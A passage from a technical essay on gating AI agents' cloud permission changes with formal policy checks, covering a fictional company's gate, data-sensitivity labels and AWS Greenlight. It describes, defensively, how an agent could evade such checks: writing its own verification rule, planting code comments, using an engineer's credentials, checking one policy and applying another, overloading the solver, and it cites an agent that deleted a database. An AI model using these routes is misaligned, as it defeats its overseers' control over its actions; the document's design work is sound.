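The model still has to identify which terms the message refers to, but it no longer defines them. If the team gets a new role, Acme changes one definition and rechecks the rules that use it. Similarly, when a reviewer withdraws approval of one formula, AutoCedar sends back only the sentence that formula came from and leaves the other approvals in place.

Shared definitions also spread mistakes. In the album example, a schema might record that somebody is a "band member" but not which band they belong to. Every formula built on it would then let members of any band download the album. No later check can detect this, because every check uses the same schema. Shared definitions deserve more of a reviewer's attention than individual rules do.

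### When the agent writes the rule as well

None of these precautions works if the agent that proposes a change also writes the rule for judging it. The agent could submit a copy of its new policy as the ceiling, and the check would pass because every policy implies itself (New ⇒ New). Bastounis and colleagues describe the same danger in mathematics, where an AI system that only has to satisfy the proof checker can change the meaning of a statement until it passes.

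This can happen without bad intent. An agent that takes "regional data" to include salaries will write Topic as both the change and the rule, then prove that the change satisfies the rule. The proof might even make matters worse, since reviewers are likely to look less closely at a verified change.

The rule should be set before the agent proposes a change, and the agent should not be able to alter it. AutoCedar fixes its floors and ceilings before the model writes a policy. When a comparison fails, AutoCedar instructs the model that a suspected conflict in the target "must be returned for review, never silently removed". AutoCedar can also use a different model for each role, including the reviewer's.

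An agent's own rule can still be useful as an extra limit. Suppose the agent states what it is trying to allow, and Acme has a ceiling that its security staff wrote. The solver can check both steps:

```
New ⇒ AgentRule    and    AgentRule ⇒ StaffCeiling
```

If both hold, the change stays within the staff's ceiling whatever the agent intended. The agent's rule can only make the check stricter, and it may catch mistakes, such as a wildcard that covers more than the agent intended. Floors need more caution, because overly generous ones caused most of AutoCedar's wrong policies. A person should approve any floor an agent writes.

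Separate models don't guarantee independence if the agent can edit what they read. In the bookstore project that Mostofa and colleagues studied, a code comment indicating that one user could see a particular book was enough to change a test's expected answer from deny to allow. Coding agents write comments all the time. If Acme drew its rules from its code in this way, an agent could add a comment that analysts may read salaries by region, and both the model writing the policy and the model writing the tests might treat it as a rule. To prevent this, Acme would have to draw the rules from a version of the code that people had approved before the agent started work.

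## Data sensitivity and other facts outside the policy

Suppose Acme gets the rule right. Its security staff and the head of reporting agree that report-job may read `reports/*` and `regional/*`, and they set this as the ceiling. An agent proposes a policy that grants exactly this access. The check passes, which is the right result because `regional/` holds only sales figures. Three weeks later, a colleague who works with Acme's clinics saves patients' records as `regional/patients.csv`, which report-job can now read.

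Analyzing the policy text cannot detect this, because the solver's formula represents a file only by its name. The policy and the ceiling test only whether that name begins with reports/ or regional/, not what the file contains. Rerunning the check after the upload therefore gives the same result, and nothing would prompt anyone to rerun it, since nobody has edited a policy.

### Tying sensitivity to something a policy can test

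The solver can reason about sensitive data once Acme ties sensitivity to a fact that a policy can test. Each of the usual ways depends on somebody handling the patients' file correctly:

| Convention | What the solver can check | Mistake that exposes the file |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | No policy in the clinics' account lets in an outsider | Somebody saves the file in another account |
| Naming rule | Report-job can't read names that begin with restricted/ | Somebody saves it under regional/ |
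| Tags | Report-job can read only files tagged as cleared | Somebody tags it as cleared |
| List of critical resources | Report-job can't read anything on the list | Nobody adds it to the list |

Separate accounts are the hardest to get wrong. Access between accounts needs permission from both sides, so if the clinics' account grants no access to other accounts, report-job can't read anything there, whatever its own policy allows. Saving a file in the wrong account is also harder than saving it in the wrong folder, because the person needs permission to write to that account. A list works well for places that everybody knows are sensitive, such as payroll/, and Acme can pass that list to CheckAccessNotGranted.

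Tags are labels that consist of a key and a value, and S3 lets customers attach them to individual files. AWS gives an example policy that allows reads only of files with the tag security: public. The way a policy tests the tag determines what happens to a file that has none:

```
Cleared files only:      tagExists AND tag = "cleared"
All but restricted ones: (NOT tagExists) OR tag ≠ "restricted"
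```

If patients.csv arrives without a tag, the first test stops report-job from reading it, but the second allows it. Acme should therefore put the first test in the ceiling. The check then rejects any policy that omits the tag condition and gives a request for an untagged file in regional/ as a counterexample. However, somebody has to tag every new sales file before the nightly job can use it.

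### How Stedi checks its own staff's access

Stedi processes invoices, purchase orders and health-insurance enrolments for other businesses. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a tool the company built to prove that nobody at Stedi, and none of its programs, can access customers' data.

Stedi's employees and deployment programs use one set of roles, and customers use another. The tool gathers the allow and deny statements from all of a role's policies into one formula, R. A template, T, describes the access in question, for example reading and writing any file in S3. The Z3 solver then works on two formulas:

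```
T AND NOT R    no solution: the role can do everything in the template
T AND R        no solution: the role can do nothing in the template
```

The tool classes the role as allowed if only the first has no solution, and as prohibited if only the second has no solution. Every other result is inconclusive.

In one run, the engineers expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but the tool found an inconclusive role that could read any file and write none. Jeon and colleagues describe this result as insufficient evidence for a definite decision, but it is definite enough for a customer, because a Stedi employee with that role could read every file. Only a "prohibited" result proves what Stedi promises. Stedi treated the inconclusive roles as a problem and changed the roles' policies.

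The tool turns each wildcard into a regular expression, which avoids Zelkova's special cases for overlapping pieces but takes longer to solve. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265 milliseconds. The slowest took 12.6 seconds, and the team had seen others take a minute or more.

The proof relies on how Stedi organises its cloud. Every identity is a role, so the tool doesn't have to model users. Stedi keeps customers' resources separate from its own. It also copies its organisation-wide policies into each customer's account, so the tool can examine the roles there without following an employee through a chain of roles across accounts.

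The 2023 version left out conditions and resource policies, so it would have missed a bucket policy that gave a Stedi role access. Leaving out a condition makes a statement look broader than it is, which is safe for an allow statement but can hide real access if the statement is a deny.

A few months later, Stedi had a problem with a condition in its role trust policies, which that version didn't cover. By then the company gave each customer a dedicated AWS account and was adding different access levels within it. According to Stedi's *We discovered an AWS access vulnerability* (2024), test users with read-only rights kept getting administrator access to their accounts. The trust policy required a tag from the user's login token to match a tag on the role. When the two tags had the same name and the policy referred to both through variables, AWS treated the condition as true regardless of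 their values.

Four people spent several hours on the problem before they found that renaming one tag solved it. They reported the bug in June 2023, and AWS fixed it for new roles that October and for existing roles in January 2024. Stedi had not yet released the feature. Ordinary tests found the bug, but a solver would have missed it even with conditions in its model, because the policy was right and the live service evaluated it wrongly.

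Stedi never has to judge whether an invoice is sensitive, because it treats everything a customer owns as sensitive. Acme's bucket holds sales figures, salaries and now patients' records, so a person or a program has to classify them by sensitivity.

### How often the labels are wrong

Most companies have too many files to sort by hand, so they scan them with programs that look for names, identity numbers and other personal data. Recent tests of these programs give very different results. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) tests several tools on 66 tables whose sensitive columns the researchers marked by hand. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) tests four tools on old scanned documents, some of which contain US Social Security numbers. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, and its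 highest sensitivity tier includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Test | What the tool had to find | Tool | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telkamp and Hulsebos | Sensitive columns | Google Cloud DLP | 63% |
| | | Presidio | 62% |
| | | Qwen3 14B | 94% |
| Larson and Leach | Documents with a Social Security number | Presidio | 97% |
| | | Amazon Comprehend | 77% |
| | | Azure's language service | 70% |
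| Vats and colleagues | Items in the highest tier | Presidio | 7% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, found 97% of the sensitive data in one test and 7% in another. Both figures are plausible because a pattern can match the fixed format of a Social Security number, but a diagnosis has no fixed format, especially across 25 languages. Larson and Leach recorded eleven kinds of sensitive data in their documents, including seven that none of the four tools could detect.

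Personal data is harder to detect in untidy text. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three small open tools on text with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. The best missed 21% of the personal data, compared with 8% in clean text.

The closest test to Acme's problem is in *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann, 2025). GPT-4o had to decide which of 163 columns in the records of 100 intensive-care patients contained personal data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on columns with and without personal data, was 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that tools still missed too much personal data for practical use.

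Some of these figures may understate how well the tools flag whole files. A tool that misses a quarter of the sensitive items in patients.csv has to recognise only one of them to flag the file. But if it misses a diagnosis in the first row, it will probably miss the diagnoses in the next thousand rows too. The language models in these tests are also older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may well do better.

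Qwen3 14B found 94% of the sensitive columns, but about a quarter of the columns it flagged were harmless. If report-job may read only cleared files, each of these false alarms keeps it from a file it may need until a person clears the file.

Even a perfect reader of text would sometimes have to guess what counts as sensitive. Two people checked the labels on 510 items in Vats and colleagues' data and disagreed more about sensitivity than about anything else. They agreed on it 90.5% of the time, but scored only 0.25 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. Sensitivity can also depend on facts outside the file. Telkamp and Hulsebos give the example of a hospital's coordinates, which may be harmless in one region but dangerous to publish in a war zone.

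Macie, AWS's scanner for S3, adds a delay. AWS's *How automated sensitive data discovery works* explains that Macie analyses a sample of files each day, that the first results can appear within 48 hours, and that a single sample may not be conclusive. Macie prioritises new files, so it might analyse patients.csv soon, but report-job runs every night and could read the file first. Macie also labels empty buckets "Not sensitive", so a rule that relied on the label would treat a new bucket as safe until Macie had examined the files people put in it.

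Scanning files before anyone can use them is safer. *Secure, Scalable and Privacy Aware Data Strategy in Cloud* (2025) describes a design in which new data goes to a landing area, where its arrival triggers a scan. A program deletes or moves any highly sensitive data the scan finds, and less serious findings go to a person. If Acme let files into regional/ only after such a scan, report-job would get patients.csv only if the scan missed it.

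### Who may change a tag

Once a policy tests a tag, changing the tag changes access. If somebody retags patients.csv from "restricted" to "cleared", report-job can read it, but comparing the old and new policies shows no difference. Retagging is therefore a permission change, and an agent that can't edit policies may still be able to grant access this way.

In November 2025, AWS extended tag-based access control to S3 buckets. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports attribute-based access control* (2025) promotes granting access by adding or modifying tags, with fewer policy updates. The feature is off by default. Turning it on can change access because existing policies may contain conditions on bucket tags. AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets* therefore recommends auditing those policies first. Once the feature is on, s3:TagResource and s3:UntagResource replace the older permissions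 for editing bucket tags, so a deny statement that names only the old permissions would no longer protect the tags.

A company can protect its tags with a service control policy (SCP). AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* gives an example for tags that assign resources to projects. The example policy stops people from retagging another project's resources or setting a project tag that differs from their own, and exempts one administrator role. It doesn't cover S3, so Acme would have to add the actions that tag files and buckets. It also doesn't require new resources to have a tag.

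Acme would want a stricter rule for sensitivity labels, under which only its security staff and its scanner may set them. A solver can help enforce this. If Acme's forbidden list includes the tagging actions, any policy that lets an agent change tags fails the check.

A policy can't protect tags from a fault in AWS itself. One Cloud Please's *Security September* (2020) reported that CloudFormation, AWS's service for setting up resources from a template, could change a bucket's tags despite an explicit deny. AWS fixed the fault, but the author still advised against using tags for access control. Stedi's bug three years later also involved tags, and no analysis of policy text would have caught either fault. Tags are useful where one folder must hold a mixture of files, but patients' records belong in a separate account.

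### What a correct label leaves out

Even if every label is right, a policy that lets report-job read the sales figures can't restrict why it reads them, because an IAM request doesn't include a reason. The program could read eu.csv for the nightly report or to choose which sales staff to dismiss. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes purpose-based access control, which compares the purpose of each access with the purposes for which the company collected the data. But the program making the request may misstate its purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes using the user's current request as evidence of purpose and limiting the agent to the permitted tools that the request justifies. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove that later uses of the data fit the purpose.

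Labels can also fail when data is copied. An analyst who may read patients' records can save a copy in a folder that the whole company can open. The policies allow both the read and the write, and the copy may have no label. Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data, so that copies and summaries inherit it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems that do this for agents, including Fides, which tracks restrictions through every step of an agent's work. Somebody still has to decide when to lift a restriction, because otherwise a yearly total that includes one restricted figure could never be shared outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests giving the agent placeholders instead of the real values. A trusted program then fills in the values after checking that the agent may output them.

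Combining harmless data sets can also produce sensitive data. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues give the example of a list of device numbers, which identifies nobody until someone joins it to a list of which employee has which device. A ceiling can't forbid the combination, because it applies to one request at a time. *Data Flow Control* (2026) proposes rules about which data a database query may combine in its result. For example, a financial analyst could query advisory data and trading data separately but not combine them. If the analyst can download both, a rule inside the database can't prevent them from being joined in a spreadsheet, so the company would have to withhold one of the data sets.

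An agent can do harm with access it needs for its work. The Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't change any permissions, and a job that has to update records can always enter wrong figures. *CI-Work* (2026) tests workplace agents that have legitimate access to material such as emails and meeting transcripts. The models could identify broad organisational boundaries but had difficulty separating the information a task required from the sensitive details around it. A company can run such tests before it deploys an agent. After deployment, it needs controls on the agent's actions, such as a cap on how much a job may delete or a delay like Railway's 48 hours.

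Finally, some applications and databases control access themselves. If Acme moves the patients' records into a database, an IAM policy may control only whether report-job can connect, while the database's own permissions control which rows and columns it can read. A proof about the IAM policy then doesn't show which patients' records the job can read. Acme would have to set permissions on rows and columns, or write the application's rules in a language such as Cedar, and check edits to those permissions or rules separately. An agent with an administrator's login to the database could open every record without changing anything in IAM.

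## Placing the check between the agent and the system

A formal check on a proposed change protects Acme only if nobody can make the change without passing it. If the agent can already edit report-job's policy, it can ignore a failed check. Acme therefore needs to put the check between the agent and AWS, and block the other ways to make the same edit.

### How a change passes through the gate

Acme can split the work among three identities. The agent can read policies and propose new ones, but it can't edit them. A checker reads policies and runs the solver. A role called applier edits policies, and only the checker can start it. A change then takes six steps:

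1. The agent submits the complete text of the new policy, the role it belongs to and the error that prompted it.
2. The checker reads the current policy from AWS and saves both documents, each with a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and altering a single character changes it.
3. The checker compares the new policy with the old one, the ceiling and the floor, and searches for new paths to sensitive data.
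4. Depending on the results, the gate applies the change, refuses it or sends it to a person.
5. The applier reads the current policy again. If its fingerprint still matches the saved one, the applier writes the saved new policy to AWS, character for character.
6. The applier reads the policy back from AWS and stores it with the results of the checks.

If the agent submitted a script that builds the policy later, the gate could check one policy and apply another. The agent also shouldn't supply the old policy for comparison, since a false, broader version would make almost any change look like a reduction.

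Suppose report-job can read the files in reports/ and, because of an old mistake, delete them too. Its ceiling allows reading in reports/ and regional/, and its floor is reading in reports/. The agent makes three proposals, one after another:

| Proposal | New ⇒ Old | New ⇒ Ceiling | Floor ⇒ New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the right to delete | Holds | Holds | Holds | Applied |
| Add reading of regional/eu.csv | Fails | Holds | Holds | Applied |
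| Allow reading of all of acme-data | Fails | Fails | Holds | Returned to the agent, then to a person |

The first proposal only reduces permissions, and it needs no approval if the gate also confirms that it removes no explicit deny. This shortcut is safe for a role's own policy, but narrowing a bucket's policy can widen access, so the gate has to check bucket policy edits against the combined policies.

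If a reduction removes the right to delete and a yearly clean-up turns out to need it, the gate will block a return to the old policy, because that would be a grant above the ceiling. Acme could let the applier restore the exact previous version for a day or two after a reduction, which would give back only access that the job had very recently.

The grant of eu.csv doesn't need a person's approval either, because Acme's security staff already decided to allow it when they wrote the ceiling. The third proposal does need approval, but the agent should get a chance to narrow it first. If the agent still asks for the whole bucket, a reviewer sees the new access and the reason, and approves one fingerprint, so the approval can't carry over to a different text.

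Acme may want to refuse some grants no matter who approves them. AWS sets such limits on the permissions that partner companies may request. Its *Policy evaluation guidelines* limit access to AWS Organizations, the service that manages a company's accounts, to read actions. They also require that any permission to obtain secrets or credentials include a condition limiting it to particular resources, name prefixes or tags.

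### What to return to the agent

AWS's comparison returns only a statement number, so Acme would need its own solver, or a search of its own, to give the agent a concrete request. A useful reply also includes the request that has to start working:

```
Result:        refused, above the ceiling
Must fail:     report-job reads acme-data/payroll/a
Must succeed:  report-job reads acme-data/regional/eu.csv
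```

Given only the first request, the agent might keep `acme-data/*` and add a deny for payroll/. The next counterexample would be in contracts/, the one after that in invoices/, and a bucket with forty folders could take about forty rounds. The "must succeed" line points the agent to the narrow repair right away.

Counterexamples can reveal real folder names, because the solver invents file names but takes folder names from the ceiling and the forbidden list. An agent influenced by malicious text could submit broad policies just to learn that a folder called redundancies/ exists. If the names are confidential, the gate can give the agent only the "must succeed" line and show the rest to a person.

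A sound check rejects every policy that exceeds the ceiling, however many times the agent tries. But an agent that keeps retrying will tend to find whatever the check doesn't cover, such as access that the ceiling allows but the job doesn't need. Retries also tire reviewers and give them more chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly approves 2% of bad proposals, and each decision is independent, an agent that submits thirty bad proposals has a 45% chance of getting at least one approved.

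Acme should therefore limit the number of attempts for each task, and count a reworded proposal as another attempt. The same reviewer should see every version, because a later one may look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the earlier ones.

### When something changes after the check

Suppose the gate waits for a person's approval, and at 4 p.m. the agent proposes adding eu.csv. At 5 p.m., an engineer discovers that report-job can read a folder of contracts and removes that access. The reviewer approves the agent's change the next morning. Because the text of that change was written before the engineer removed the access, applying it lets report-job read the contracts again, even though nobody involved made a mistake.

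Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Comparing fingerprints in step 5 closes most of the gap, because the applier would detect that the policy had changed and return the proposal for a new check. A short gap remains between reading the policy and writing it. AWS's operation for replacing a role's policy has no option to write only if the policy is unchanged, so Acme needs a single applier that handles one change at a time.

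A check's result also goes out of date when somebody edits the bucket's policy, a permissions boundary or the ceiling, if the result depends on it. Acme could fingerprint every document that a check used, but rerunning the comparisons just before applying the change is simpler, since they take a fraction of a second. The search for paths can take much longer, so a change that needs it should hold up the next change until the search has finished.

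### Missing results and missing values

A check can end without an answer because the solver ran out of time, the checker crashed or the document contained something that the tool couldn't read. Whether the change then goes through may depend on one line of code:

```
if result != "FAIL": apply      a timeout lets the change through
if result == "PASS": apply      a timeout stops the change
```

The two lines behave identically in every test where the solver finishes. A similar fault occurs when a tool searches a set of files for policies, finds none because somebody changed the format, and reports success. The gate should compare the number of policies found with the number expected and stop if they differ.

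Some values don't exist until deployment. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud resources from text files, first produces a plan of what it will change. If the files create a bucket with a random name and a policy that refers to it, the plan may show the whole policy only as "known after apply", so the checker has no policy to check. A CloudFormation template can contain a placeholder for the name, but it keeps the policy's structure.

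For a placeholder, the checker can let the solver choose the value. This is sound because the proof then covers every name the bucket could get, but it will reject many good changes because one possible name is acme-data. When the whole policy is missing, Acme has to deploy in two stages. Terraform creates the bucket first, and the policy goes through the gate once the name exists. The extra stage slows deployments, which teams that create many resources at once will notice.

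### Emergencies

In an emergency, an engineer may need access that exceeds the permission limit, or the check itself may be broken. If there is no official way to bypass the check, people will keep an unofficial one, such as an administrator's password in a drawer.

Acme could keep an emergency role that two people must agree to use. A date condition in the policy can end the access after a few hours, even if nobody removes it. The emergency version of the policy should never become the baseline for later comparisons. A person should also have to request the override, because if it switched on whenever the checker stopped responding, an agent could get past the gate by submitting policies that overload the solver.

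During an attack, the urgent change may be to remove access. In *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, Knight (2026) reports that Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, said in an interview that an attacker had recently tripped one of the company's decoy sensors within 87 seconds. People at Amazon still approve countermeasures that could be intrusive. Acme can likewise apply a cut-off at once if it leaves the floors intact, and ask a person first if it would stop the nightly report or lock out administrators.

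### Four positions for the gate

The checks can run in several places, and each misses different routes to a permission change:

| Position | What it examines | Routes that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | The policy as somebody drafts it | Any edit made elsewhere, or by an agent that skips the check |
| Code review pipeline | Terraform plans and CloudFormation templates | Direct edits through AWS's console, command line or programming interface |
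| Tool-call gateway | Each tool call that an agent sends through it | Credentials on the agent's machine, other gateways, changes hidden inside a script |
| Organisation-wide limits | Every request by a principal they cover | The management account, exempted roles, changes that happen outside AWS |

Mistakes take the least effort to fix when a check in the editor catches them, because the agent can correct the draft in seconds. But the agent can usually skip that check, so a later gate is still necessary, and the editor check only reduces the number of mistakes that reach it.

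The pipeline is a better place for the decision because it has the full text, the reason for the change and a record of who approved it, and it can block deployment. But it also has weak points. If the pipeline's instructions are in the same repository as the policies, an agent could delete the check in the same change that needs checking. On GitHub, an approval may remain valid after somebody adds new code, unless the repository's owner turns on the setting that cancels it. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved, but an edit in AWS's console doesn't update that record.

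Direct edits are the larger problem. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop while signed in to AWS's command line. The agent needed details about the company's AWS environment, so it used the engineer's credentials. The story comes from the deployment of a product meant to prevent this, but agents can get access this way. If the engineer had been able to edit policies, the agent could have edited them without going through the pipeline.

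A tool-call gateway intercepts the agent's actions one at a time. According to AWS's documentation, the AgentCore gateway builds a Cedar request from the caller's identity in the login token, an action based on the tool's name, and the arguments of the call. This is enough for a tool that issues refunds, but much less useful for one that runs scripts. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) describes a single tool, RunScript, that covers more than 15,000 AWS operations. A gateway that identifies actions by tool name would treat listing a bucket's files and rewriting its policy as the same action, with different text in the argument.

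Organisation-wide limits, such as AWS's SCPs, cover requests whichever route they take. An SCP could contain this rule:

```
Deny if  a changes permissions
    AND  p is not the applier
```

This rule would block both the agent on the laptop and the script, because neither acts as the applier. According to RedMonk, AWS also has condition keys that separate agents' actions from people's, and an SCP could use them to restrict only agents. But if an agent used a person's credentials on the ordinary command line, its actions would probably look like the person's. A rule that names the only permitted role avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recognising agents.

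The hard part is listing everything that changes permissions. Besides replacing a role's policy, the list has to include detaching a boundary, changing who may assume a role, restoring an old version of a policy, editing a bucket's policy, granting the use of an encryption key and changing a tag used in a policy's conditions. AWS also adds operations every year. An SCP can force changes through the gate, but the gate has to compare the old policy with the new one because an SCP can't. Some changes don't appear in AWS as permission edits, such as adding somebody to a group in the company's staff directory when a role trusts that group.

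Acme would therefore put the deciding check in the pipeline and use an SCP to block permission changes made any other way. AWS's periodic analysis in Access Analyzer can reveal a change that gets past these controls. For experiments, an agent can edit policies freely in a separate development account with no link to Acme's real data.

### How much work is left for people

The case against having people approve each step rests mostly on experience. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users think constant approval defeats the purpose of automation, because agents are always waiting for somebody. The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda, quoted by CBINEWS, makes much the same point about consent fatigue as AWS did. Both points are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements of how many permission changes reviewers see, how long each review takes,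 or how many bad changes they let through.

If an agent at Acme submits 50 changes in an afternoon and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes more than four hours. If the gate settles 45 of them, people can review the other five in 25 minutes. The saving depends on the ceiling. If it is too low, ordinary changes go to reviewers, who may respond by raising it until almost everything passes.

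Acme can test the gate before giving it the power to refuse changes. In the same CBINEWS article, the analyst Frank Dickson advises companies to run new rules in log-only mode and review what they would have blocked. A month of logs would show how many proposals need a person, and two reviewers could judge a sample of the rest to see what the gate would have let through. Dickson also recommends naming an owner for every rule and keeping a person involved in any irreversible action.

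### AWS Greenlight

AWS began previewing Greenlight, a commercial gate for agents' actions, on 1 December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that the service blocks an agent's access to all tools and network destinations by default, and a team decides which to allow. The team then selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. According to KBY Technologies, the service starts with baseline rules against dangers such as data sharing and privilege escalation.

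Before the rules take effect, Greenlight translates them into logic, flags any that conflict, and checks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. The team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block. Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to an AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. The gateway or sandbox blocks calls that break a rule before they run, and the agent cannot see or change the rules.

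A year earlier, AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) had already described AgentCore's Cedar policies as enforced outside the agent. In Dickson's view, Greenlight adds an analysis of every order in which an agent could call its tools, rules that depend on what has already happened in a task, and a search for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

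Acme's own gate shows why order is important. Suppose an agent has one tool that checks a policy and another that applies it, and Acme writes this rule:

```
apply(document) is allowed only if
    check(anything) returned "pass" earlier in the task
```

A search through possible sequences of calls finds the flaw, which is that the agent can check the narrow repair, get a pass, and then apply the broad one. Examining calls one at a time would miss this, because each call is legitimate on its own. The rule should require that the check passed for the same document the agent applies. Computer scientists usually write such rules in temporal logic, which has terms for "earlier", "always" and "eventually". In Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026), Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, discusses using temporal logic to specify how agents may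 behave.

The search for combined permissions addresses the same kind of danger as the two edits to Acme's deployer role, but among an agent's tools instead of IAM policies. An agent that is allowed to read customers' records and email any address can leak the records, although a separate review of either permission might find nothing wrong.

After deployment, a team can give Greenlight records of the agent's activity, and the service proposes new rules for approval. AWS expects Greenlight to need fewer human decisions over time. That could mean the rules are getting better, but it could also mean they are getting looser, as rules inferred from past activity can. A team should therefore also compare each update with a fixed limit.

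### What Greenlight's proofs assume

AWS's documentation is frank about the limits, according to Dickson's account in CBINEWS. It lists the assumptions behind each kind of result, down to how numbers round. Several of them would affect Acme:

| Limit | What could go wrong at Acme |
|---|---|
| The analysis trusts what tools report | A faulty checking tool returns "pass" for the broad repair, and the agent may apply it |
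| It doesn't know who is an administrator unless a rule or a call supplies this | A rule reserved for administrators has nothing to test |
| A rule about one spelling of a value doesn't cover another | A rule blocks `acme-data`, but a tool also accepts `s3://acme-data` |
| The permission check covers only the runtime and gateway named | The agent reaches AWS through a second gateway |
| Some questions have no conclusive result | Nobody knows whether a sequence that breaks the rule exists |

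None of these is a fault in the logic. Every proof needs a boundary, and it helps to have AWS write it down. Dickson suggests treating each "verified, provided that..." result as a list of things the customer still has to confirm. Acme could do this for the second gateway with an SCP, but for the faulty tool it would need to test the tool itself.

Bellamkonda asks what happens when an agent attempts something that no rule covers. Unapproved tools stay blocked by default, but it is less clear whether the service would allow an unexpected use of an approved tool, refuse it or ask a person. AWS has not yet released support for agents that hand work to one another, and has published no terms for moving rules to another supplier.

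Greenlight checks tool calls, as AgentCore's Cedar policies do, so it also wouldn't replace comparing the policies themselves. Acme could use it to ensure that no agent applies an IAM policy before checking it, but a tool such as Access Analyzer would still have to do the checking.

### AWS's claims about reliability

In *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues for Greenlight on the grounds that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The figure is nearly 37% if the errors are independent and a single one spoils the task. An AWS director told Millward that the service gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement".

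Garman's 0.1% figure covers every kind of error, but Greenlight can stop only those that break a rule. For example, the gateway would not stop an agent from refunding an allowed amount to the wrong customer. If half of the errors broke a rule, and the agent recovered every time the gateway stopped it, the chance of a correct run would rise from 37% to about 61%.

Garman also said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", but Platzer's objection about translating English into logic applies here too. Wheatley writes that companies will have to test each rule only once, but a proof has to be rerun whenever somebody changes a rule or gives the agent another tool.

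AWS's evidence for Greenlight so far is its long experience with automated reasoning in other services and a list of customers. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that agents follow airline policies, and Pogorelec reports that the mortgage-software firm LoanLogics wants an audit trail for each decision. AWS has not published how many harmful calls Greenlight blocks, how many useful ones it blocks by mistake, or how often its analysis is inconclusive. Dickson cautions that customer commitments are not the same as proof in production.

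### Identities for agents, and Microsoft's toolkit

At the same event AWS announced IAM for agents, which will give each agent, and any agent it starts, its own identity and credentials. This would make Acme's gate easier to build, because it is hard to stop an agent from editing policies while it signs in as an engineer. AWS says an agent should have no more access than the person it works for. That limit is too loose for permission changes, because an administrator may edit any policy, and so could the administrator's agent unless Acme removes that right from the agent. KBY Technologies notes that AWS has yet to explain how the new identities will relate to existing roles, and that an identity helps only if its permissions are narrow.

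Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. Dickson describes it in CBINEWS as a gatekeeper that, like AgentCore's policies, enforces rules from outside the agent. A company that uses both the toolkit and AgentCore would have to keep two sets of rules consistent, and an action that one gateway blocks may still be possible through the other.
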